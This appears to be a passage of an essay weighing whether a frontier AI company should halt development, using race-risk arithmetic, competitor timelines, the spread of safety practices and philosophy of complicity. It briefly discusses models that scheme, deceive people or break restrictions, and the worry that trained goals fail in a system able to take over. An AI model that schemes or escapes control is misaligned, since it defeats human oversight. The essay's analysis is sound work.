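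One company's halt could lower the risk by leaving more time for safety work. Suppose each company is equally likely to reach dangerous AI at any moment in the next three years, independently of the others. The first of three companies would get there after nine months on average, and the first of two after twelve. If safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year, a rate Bostrom uses in his tables on timing, three extra months would take only about half a point off a 20% risk, well short of 3.3 points.

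The other source is reduced pressure, and the race model is more encouraging here. If three equal teams know one another's capabilities and run a 20% risk, removing one at random lowers the risk to 14%. That six-point reduction would be more than enough, but it is an average over all possible rankings of the teams. Once the ranking is known, the leader's safety depends only on its margin over the runner-up, so a third-placed company doesn't change the risk by leaving. If the leader leaves, the runner-up moves into first place and takes only as much care as its own margin over the next company allows.

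All of this assumes that only the first powerful AI can cause the catastrophe. If each company's AI is a separate danger, the chance that at least one of the three goes wrong is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 42%. Without the careful company it is 36%, so its halt helps even if no rival changes anything. The incidents of 2026 look like this case, because several companies' systems misbehaved within months of one another. The original assumption becomes more plausible if recursive self-improvement lets one company get far ahead and control what the others can do. Leaders who expect that have a reason to stay in the race, but if they expect several comparable systems, they mostly have a reason to leave.

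### How close the rivals are

In October 2026 the leading American companies were almost level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of overall capability. Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. By 11 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If Anthropic left now, OpenAI and Google would still be competing hard with each other. This suggests that the relief from reduced pressure would be small, perhaps less than the 3.3 points in the example.

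Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's gap as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier, and it will keep widening until the next strong open release.

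Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put an earlier Chinese model four to seven months behind, and previous open models six to ten months behind. These figures all compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real lead is probably longer.

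The value of a few months' lead depends on how fast the companies are progressing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying its pace, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

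Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, though the internal models rule that out.

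The finding gives a leader reasons both for and against a halt. At double speed, three months of development cover what used to take six, so a halt by the fastest company prevents more progress than it would have a year earlier. But if rivals are accelerating too, they will surpass the halted company's last model sooner, which shortens the time the halt gains for safety work. Open models have stayed within a few months of the frontier all year, which suggests that Anthropic isn't the only company accelerating.

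### Who would pick up the business

A halted company's customers could switch to other models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, which they estimate at more than $65 billion a year. On Raschka's figures, a free model could match the halted company's best product in about three months. Customers who need the best model would move to OpenAI or Google well before then.

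Where the staff would go is uncertain. Researchers move between these companies, as Coxon did, and many would get offers within days if Anthropic closed. Some might refuse to build elsewhere what their employer had judged too dangerous. A company that stayed open and moved its researchers to alignment would keep more of them, as long as it could afford their salaries.

The chips wouldn't disappear either. If a closing company gave up its rented data centres, rivals would probably take them over, and the halt could end up increasing the risk. If it kept the chips for safety research and existing customers, rivals would have to wait for new ones. They might not wait long, because Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. A halt that keeps the company's people and chips occupied therefore does more good than closing the company.

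### If China moved ahead

The best-known argument against stopping, which Amodei relies on, is that if the United States slows down enough to lose its lead, a Chinese developer will build the most advanced AI, and the world will face the same danger under a worse government. Anthropic argues in a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

That argument is about the whole American industry and applies poorly to a halt by one company. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of Moonshot. The American lead would shrink only by Anthropic's margin over the next American company, which was about zero in October.

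This argument has more force against a halt by all the American companies, and it also bears on Amodei's own proposal. He wants an extra year or two for alignment work. If the American companies' lead is three to seven months, they would lose it by taking that long, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or the lead grew. Anthropic hopes the lead will grow and, according to The Decoder, thinks it could reach 12 to 24 months if the government closed loopholes in chip export rules and stopped distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

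The size of the American lead depends partly on what American companies do. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If Chinese models have improved by copying American ones, they should improve more slowly if American companies merely withhold new releases. *America First* suggests that American companies could therefore slow down together and keep their lead, though it calls this speculation.

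Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In Senate testimony on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most significant factor the United States can control. If he is right, export policy protects the US lead more than any single training run does. Krueger likewise thinks the race in general could not continue at anything like its present pace without huge supplies of chips and energy.

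Chinese leaders may not be in the AI race that Americans fear. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on China, says that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry, health care and government rather than build human-level general AI. This is only partly reassuring, because he also notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, and a company like Moonshot can try to build frontier AI whatever planners in Beijing prefer.

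In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace questions whether AI development is an arms race, because a country gains nothing by winning a race to build AI that kills everyone. That argument depends on how high the risk is and how bad a Chinese victory would be. She also argues that people who treat the race as inevitable help to create it, since each side then cites the other as its reason to hurry, and this is hard to deny.

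Whether American companies should slow down depends partly on how much worse a Chinese-led future would be. As a rough calculation, suppose that slowing down cuts their own risk of causing an existential catastrophe from 20% to 10% but raises China's chance of developing the technology first from 10% to 40%, and that a Chinese developer would run a 20% risk either way. Slowing down is better unless a safe Chinese-led future is worth less than three-quarters as much as a safe American-led one. Someone who expects Chinese leadership to bring permanent worldwide dictatorship could reasonably value it below that. A leader who invokes China should be able to say roughly how much worse that future would be, because a mild preference for American leadership can't justify racing at a 20% risk.

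### Whether a halt would move anyone else

A halt could also change what other people believe. Executives lose little by warning about the risk, but a company that gave up its lead and much of its revenue would be far harder to dismiss. Legislators might ask what evidence had led it to stop.

In the worked case, the halt must lower the rivals' risk by an average of 3.3 percentage points. A one-in-three chance of prompting regulation that cut their risk from 20% to 10% would be just enough on its own. So would a chance of about 22% of leading to a joint stop that cut it to 5%. A leader who thinks the odds are well below these would need other reasons to expect the required reduction.

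The available evidence concerns much smaller steps. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and ABC News reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's promise prompted OpenAI's, because OpenAI had published its own support for common standards, and for slowing down if necessary, days before Amodei's essay appeared. Matching a promise to admit evaluators also requires a company to give up far less than matching a halt. A rival could respond to a halt by hiring the company's researchers and courting its customers.

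A halt is more likely to influence others if the company's leader explains it. Publishing the test results that alarmed the company would give regulators evidence to act on, whereas an unexplained halt may look as if the company has run out of money or ideas. The company could also say what would make it start again, such as a matching halt by competitors or a passed evaluation. But a company that is no longer at the frontier may have less say over everyone else's safety practices, which is the premise of Anthropic's Race to the Top.

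### A delay instead of an exit

The worked case treats a halt as permanent, but a company could instead stop for six months, keep its staff and return with a safer system. Suppose the delay halves the careful company's chance of being first, from one in three to one in six, and the extra work halves its own risk to 5%. If the rivals' risk stays the same, the total risk is then 17.5%, compared with 16.7% if the company had continued and 20% if it had left for good. The delay would be justified if it lowered the rivals' risk by just over one percentage point.

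A company with a real lead may not need any relief. A developer six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety and still finish first, so in the example its risk would fall to 5% while its chance of winning stayed the same. Judging by public models, Anthropic had no such lead over OpenAI in October. It would lose ground from the first week of a delay, and if it then set aside all other work to catch up, it might lose much of the safety it had gained.

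## Does a careful company at the front make the outcome safer?

By staying in the race, a careful company might make its rivals safer, as well as improving the odds that careful people build the first powerful AI. Amodei gives this as the reason Anthropic exists. The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how.
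3. A careful company at the frontier can do safety research on the strongest models, set practices that others copy, and get a hearing from governments.
4. These gains outweigh the harm the company does by speeding up the race.

If Anthropic alone stopped, its close rivals would almost certainly carry on. But governments could stop all of them, so a company can't use this argument to oppose a government halt. The other premises are harder to establish.

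### How the Race to the Top works

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes the Race to the Top as a process in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes other companies to adopt it. He denies that it means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because they liked a particular practice there. When a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

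This is plausible, because frontier companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but worries that candidates will praise the practice just to get hired at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about. Another drawback is that each time the mechanism works, a rival has failed to hire someone who cared enough about safety to choose an employer by it.

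Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension, though he thinks its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote, he adds that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. So to justify taking the lead, he would have to show how much more influence a company gains by being first instead of a close second.

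### Whether safety research needs a frontier company

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. The worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them.

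These are good reasons to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but they don't show that the researchers must work for a company that builds them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, builds no frontier models, yet it has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. Anyone with enough computing power can also study the internals of open models that are a few months behind the best.

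Outsiders depend on whatever access a company gives them, and they can't decide how it trains its next model. Anthropic also says someone has to build new research into real systems quickly, which is easier from inside. A frontier company's advantage therefore seems larger in applying safety research than in making discoveries. If today's models are the gold mine of insight Amodei describes, a company could study them for a year without building their successors.

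A frontier company's influence on governments is harder to judge. Amodei has used his position to propose legislation, while Coxon reached a mass audience by leaving. Amodei also points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges by AI companies, advocates steps similar to those in his September essay, but the similarity doesn't show that the essay led to the pledges.

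### Which practices have spread

Safety frameworks are the clearest success for a careful company influencing its rivals. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei says the other companies all followed within a few months. OpenAI did so in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, but Meta took 17 months.

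METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and that four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax. IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents.

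The practice did spread from Anthropic, but governments deserve part of the credit, since most of these companies published only after making a promise at an international summit. A company can also publish a policy without fully committing to it. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 was generally considered the strongest model in September 2023, so the practice that rivals have copied most widely came from a company that wasn't in the lead. This is only one case and can't settle the matter, but it doesn't support the argument for being first.

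Giving evaluators employee-level access, which Amodei and Altman both promised on 12 September, is a newer practice and a greater burden on a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

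OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Under one of them, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", investigating whether its models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks that the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but that the promise remains unmet. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention what Altman had said in September.

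So within about two months, a direct competitor had adopted a weaker version of the practice. That version is still useful because Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should let outsiders see what OpenAI held back.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, is the safety technique that has spread furthest. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, developed it partly as safety research. Companies everywhere adopted it because it makes models more useful, and it helped turn GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT. Anthropic acknowledges that people debate whether this was safety research, but insists that it was. The technique's success is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy a practice that delayed their products or made them worse, such as spending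 an extra year on alignment, which Amodei now recommends.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did to the pace

OpenAI's founders started with much the same argument. In a May 2015 email that came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI (2015) launched as a non-profit that December and said that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

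OpenAI then sped up the race considerably. Anthropic says that in 2019 several of its future founders developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power, and that the same team led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that the release set off a "code red" at Google, which launched a test version of its own chatbot about two months later. Google already had the researchers and money to build such systems, so a race would probably have happened without OpenAI, but OpenAI made it start sooner.

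Amodei told an interviewer at CFR that he and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they felt its leaders weren't taking the technology's dangers seriously. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. Amodei says the company delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race". By waiting, Anthropic probably gave up the success that ChatGPT had instead, and OpenAI started the race anyway. Few outsiders knew that the model existed, so the episode is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy restraint they could see.

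Once Anthropic took the lead, it put pressure on the other companies. *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI responded to the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. OpenAI had been pursuing video generators, consumer devices and chips. To catch up, it released a series of models aimed at coding and other professional work, and put its president, Greg Brockman, in charge of overhauling its products. Competition over coding matters more than competition over video would, because programming is one of the main skills an AI needs to help build its successor. Anthropic's biggest commercial success has thus intensified competition in the area Hubinger fears most.

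OpenAI would have faced pressure from other competitors even without Anthropic. Altman declared his own code red in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, and Fortune (2025) attributed it to pressure from Google and other rivals.

These histories also show how easily the argument leads to more competitors, even if each founder sincerely expects to be the careful one. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use it to justify starting another company, as OpenAI's founders did and Anthropic's did later. Musk went on to found xAI in 2023.

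Nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of Anthropic. At the rate of safety progress assumed earlier, reaching it six months sooner would add about one percentage point to a 20% risk. Anthropic's good influence would then have to remove more than one point to make the outcome safer. Better practices at OpenAI and Google could plausibly do that, but only if they reduce the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. Most of the evidence about which practices have spread concerns documents and access for evaluators.

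### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces its competitors to do both. He considers this a poor bargain because he thinks the "top" Anthropic offers is still "woefully inadequate". He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution will also be enough for much more capable systems, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

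Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence supports this objection. Rivals who copied everything Anthropic does would also have no plan. Copying could still help if Anthropic's practices included slowing down until there was a plan, so Amodei's move towards pacing matters. So far, though, he has asked for pacing mainly through legislation and agreements, and no company has shown that it will slow down because another has.

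Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that no present method can make a superintelligence safe, whoever uses it. Training rewards a system for how it behaves, and the goals it ends up with may match its makers' wishes only in situations like those in training. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A company can correct such mismatches while its systems are weak, but it can't be sure the corrections will hold in a system powerful enough to take over. If they fail there, nobody gets a second attempt. If this is right, having a careful company build superintelligence first would be barely safer than having a rival do it.

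The weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's case is its certainty. Nobody has trained a superintelligence, and we can't tell from evolution how precisely training would shape one, because training is much more deliberate and researchers can inspect a model, alter its training and try again. But their objection still matters to a leader who is less certain. The less a leader trusts present methods, the less good they can expect the company to do by being first, and the more the case for taking part depends on the company's influence over rivals and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares would want that influence used to win a binding stop, and would consider it wasted on spreading slightly better testing.

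### Why Carlsmith joined anyway

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in late 2025 why he was joining Anthropic to help write the specification of Claude's character and values. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, much of it studying AI risk. He shares most of the critics' premises. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, that Anthropic could play an important part in that, and that no company or government has an adequate plan. He also thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway.

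He nevertheless thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation. It can study frontier models and share the results, set norms, demonstrate frightening model behaviour, and support regulation and pauses. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about the world's prospects. But he cautions that this comparison also depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since they might do more good spread across other companies, governments and non-profits.

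Some readers thought his post made a better case against taking the job than for it. But his position is consistent, because he was deciding where one person could do the most good. He says he might be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good overall. Amodei can't use that reasoning. An employee can take the company's course as given and try to improve it, but its leader chooses the course and is responsible for the harm as well as the improvements.

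Carlsmith writes in his essay that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on the company doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. Warning that its own product is too dangerous to build could do that much damage.

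### What would show that the strategy is failing

In 2023 Anthropic described a "pessimistic scenario" in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable. It said it would then try to prove this and sound the alarm so that institutions could prevent dangerous AI from being developed. In a slightly less hopeless case, its role might include "halting AI progress in the meantime". It warned that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, and concluded that it should act as though it might be in such a scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. After Hubinger's admission, it is hard to see what that evidence would be. The document also names no test result that would trigger the alarm.

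Apollo's work inside OpenAI should end around March 2027. If OpenAI doesn't widen access after that, or Anthropic narrows its own to match, access will have shrunk instead of grown, which would count against the strategy. The evidence against it would be stronger if Anthropic dropped a burdensome safeguard because its rivals had none, since they would then be setting its standards.

Independent tests could also check whether Anthropic's care makes its models safer. If its models deceive people and break out of restrictions as often as rival models of similar ability, there is little reason to prefer that Anthropic be first. If each new Claude prompts rivals to release models sooner, and two or three such rounds pass without any rival delaying a release for safety, Anthropic will have good evidence that it is speeding rivals up more than it is making them cautious.

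## Is a leader responsible for what would happen anyway?

Suppose a leader concludes that a halt would change very little, because rivals would build much the same thing at much the same time. It may seem to follow that the leader does nothing wrong by continuing. In full, the replaceability argument goes like this:

1. If this company halts, others will build equally dangerous AI about as soon.
2. So nobody would be any safer if it halted.
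3. The harm an act leads to can make it wrong only if there would have been less harm without it.
4. So the danger doesn't make it wrong for the leader to continue.

The factual premises may be false, since a halt might change more than the leader thinks. Philosophers have debated the moral premise for fifty years, mostly using imagined cases of people who take morally objectionable jobs.

### Small differences and no difference

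In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist considering a job in chemical and biological weapons research. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't simply dismiss this argument. He distinguishes it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

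That claim often comes from comparing the contribution with the whole problem. A donor can save a life without ending a famine. Similarly, a halt that cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, though it might look futile. (A halt that raised the risk by the same amount would be equally bad.) In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit points out that nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

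People can also divide a harm so finely that nobody notices any one person's part in it. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes only one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit does a hundredth of the total harm. By the same principle, a company that slightly increases the pressure on its rivals is responsible for that increase, even if nobody can measure it.

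If a substitute would do exactly what the scientist would do, Glover considers the side effects of refusing. A scientist who refuses can do more useful research. His refusal also makes weapons work a little less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects can build on themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling. Glover admits that refusing might have few side effects if the scientist is obscure, with a large family and no other job. If these effects don't outweigh the reasons for taking the job, he thinks the scientist may take it. The case is different for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell, because people would notice his refusal, and the head of a frontier company is much more like Russell than like the obscure scientist.

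The replaceability argument also removes one of the leader's main reasons for continuing. A leader who disclaims responsibility for the danger because rivals would build the same AI just as soon can't take credit for its cures either, since rivals would deliver those just as soon. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, makes the same point about charity work. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, taking the job saves only one more a week. If a company is fully replaceable, its leader's decision to continue mainly affects who gets the money and power. That is a poor reason to take part in something that might kill everyone, and even a fairly weak moral objection would outweigh it.

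### A keener rival

Leaders more often say that their replacement would be worse. Bernard Williams describes a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George has just qualified as a chemist, has small children and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will probably go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously.

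If only outcomes count, George should take the job, because his family would benefit and the research would go more slowly. Williams objects that this leaves out George's integrity. He argues that George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who George is, and that George has a special responsibility for his own actions that he doesn't have for what others do after he refuses. Glover replies that other people may suffer so that George can avoid doing wrong himself.

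They also disagree about Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. An officer offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept but denies that this is obvious. Glover thinks someone who let all twenty die to protect his own integrity would be thinking too much about himself. If a company's rivals are much more dangerous, its leader is in a position like Jim's and has a strong reason to continue. The captives would presumably beg Jim to accept, and well-informed members of the public might ask the careful company to keep developing AI. But unlike the captives, who can see the firing squad, the public has to rely largely on the leader's word that the rivals are worse.

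MacAskill argues that an altruist may do best to take a job in a harmful industry if they would do no more harm there than their replacement. If they would do more, the harm must be an unintended side effect of a much greater good. He excludes jobs such as contract killing. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler also deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have.

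George and Schindler reduce the harm by producing less, whereas frontier companies try to produce at least as much as their rivals. To use George's defence, a leader would have to develop AI more slowly than the replacement would. Otherwise the leader has to show that the company's safety work and influence outweigh what it adds to the race, which is the argument for the Race to the Top.

George's laboratory also has only one vacancy, which either he or the keener chemist will fill. The AI race has no fixed number of places, so Anthropic's founders added a competitor rather than keeping a more reckless company out. The comparison with George works better for a chief executive who might resign and be replaced by the board than for one who could halt the whole company. Even with ordinary jobs, replaceability is hard to establish. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours once promoted the argument,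 but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it warned that people need much more detailed analysis before they can be confident that a job makes little difference.

### If every leader reasons this way

Suppose three frontier companies are building a dangerous system, and each leader says truthfully that the other two would carry on if theirs stopped. If all three stopped, nobody would build it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if "someone else would have done it" excuses one leader, it excuses all three, so nobody is responsible for what they all do. To avoid this result, Thompson counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had done enough to produce that outcome.

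Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes any difference, given what the other does, but both are plainly murderers. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, which contradicts the moral premise of the replaceability argument. However, *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* reports that Frank Jackson sees no mistake here that consequentialists need to avoid. Still, anyone who keeps the premise can condemn the gunmen only for their intentions or characters, and must hold, implausibly, that neither shot was wrong because of its effects.

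Parfit defines the group that does the harm as the smallest set of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently. Suppose a reckless company would build the system whatever others did, while a careful company races only to limit the damage and would stop if the reckless one did. Only the reckless company then belongs to the group. A leader who really would stop if the others did may therefore be right to say that the others caused the harm.

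That defence fails if all three leaders are waiting for one another. Parfit accepts that each person in such a case may be making the outcome as good as possible, given what the others do, yet they act wrongly as a group because together they could have done better. Perhaps none of the three has a duty to stop alone, but each has a strong reason to try to arrange a joint stop, and saying "we would if they did" does little to bring one about.

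His principle for harmful groups is stricter. A member acts wrongly if the group's acts together harm people, the harm is greatest when everyone takes part, and the members know this and expect enough of the others to act. Leaders cite their rivals' determination to continue as an excuse, but under this principle, expecting rivals to continue is part of what makes continuing wrong. A company can avoid this conclusion if its participation lowers the danger.

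Christopher Kutz (2010) argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not they make a difference. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that about 1,000 planes and 8,000 airmen took part, and that just as many people would have died if one plane had stayed behind. Levine would not accuse any single airman of homicide, but he thinks each owes regret and self-examination that someone at home in Iowa does not.

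This account fits people who work for the same company, because they share its aim. Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* discusses Kutz's example of Miriam, a pacifist whose research is funded by the Defense Department and will probably be used in weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. A safety researcher whose results help a company release its next, more capable model can't easily claim to be separate from the company's project either.

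Unlike the Dresden crews, who had a common mission, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to beat each other. Lawson (2013) would widen Kutz's principle to cover everyone who knowingly takes part in a collective harm. That would include rival leaders who understand the effects of their race, but perhaps also their chip suppliers and many of their customers.

Even then, being responsible for a collective harm doesn't settle what to do about it. Levine mentions the fast ring road around Washington, where crashes kill about one person a day. A driver who slowed down alone would make the road slightly more dangerous. Drivers may share some responsibility for the deaths and still have good reason to keep up with the traffic.

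### What to do, whom to blame and what the law may stop

In discussing the argument that "someone else will", Glover mainly asks what the scientist should do, while Thompson asks who is responsible for the result, which may explain why they seem to disagree. A third question is whether the state may use the law to stop the leader. The table gives the answers that seem most plausible when the risk is grave.

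| Case | Should the leader continue? | Is the leader to blame for continuing? | May the law stop the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would do the same harm | No, since little but private gain is at stake | Yes, for taking part | Yes, though stopping only this company achieves little |
| Rivals would do worse harm, and the leader continues to prevent it | Yes, if there is no safer option | No, or very little | Only together with its rivals |
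| Rivals would do worse harm, but the leader continues for the money | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the motive | Only together with its rivals |
| Every leader would stop if the others did | Only while working for a joint stop | Yes, if they make no serious attempt | Yes, all of them at once |
| The leader has studied the risk carefully and wrongly thinks it small | No, unless rivals would do worse | Very little | Yes |

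Glover warns against confusing judging an act with judging the person who did it. A leader who gave up a fortune to halt a product, knowing that a far more reckless company would take the lead, might deserve admiration and still have made the wrong choice.

A legislature could stop a company whose leader has behaved well, if the danger to other people is great enough and the rule treats companies fairly. Similarly, a health authority can quarantine a traveller who caught a dangerous infection through no fault of their own. This reasoning applies to public authorities acting under law and doesn't justify private individuals using force. The objection that others would build the product anyway is weak against such a law, because the law can bind them too. The objection is somewhat stronger if one country stops its own companies and foreign rivals continue.

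### Executives and employees

A company can usually replace an engineer who resigns. A chief executive can withhold a release, stop a training run or move researchers to safety work, although the board and investors may resist. Executives can also sign agreements with rivals, publish a conditional commitment and ask governments for rules that bind everyone. George could only accept the job or refuse it. Because a chief executive has many more options, the fact that a unilateral halt would be useless doesn't justify carrying on as before.

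When officials say "I had no choice", Thompson takes them to mean that they didn't choose the options. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who in a storm must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for his decision, but he didn't cause the storm, whereas Altman and Amodei helped to create the race that now limits their choices. A founder could therefore be right to continue now and still be to blame for having made that the best remaining option. Someone who joined an AI company in 2026 bears much less of that blame.

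George needed the wage to support his family, but AI founders don't have that excuse. Their wealth gives them a motive to conclude that staying in the race is best for the world. It also suggests that they are hard to replace, because investors who back a founder usually expect a substitute to do worse. MacAskill recognises that well-meaning people in lucrative jobs may gradually adopt their colleagues' values, and suggests that they declare their intentions publicly or bind themselves legally in advance. A chief executive could similarly publish the conditions under which the company would stop.

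Pauer-Studer adds that people tend to describe their own part in a harmful organisation favourably, and that some deceive themselves. She would test the description against the organisation's rules and aims. An executive who claims to run a safety project that sells AI only incidentally would need to show that the company decides which models to release and whom to promote on the basis of safety.

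Thompson observes that when many people contribute to a disaster, the harm may far exceed the sum of what each person did, even after investigators have blamed everyone they can. He therefore wants organisations to make specific people responsible in advance for watching for dangerous structures and changing them or recommending changes. There would be no investigators after an extinction, so only responsibility that someone accepts beforehand could help.

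### Acting against one's own estimate

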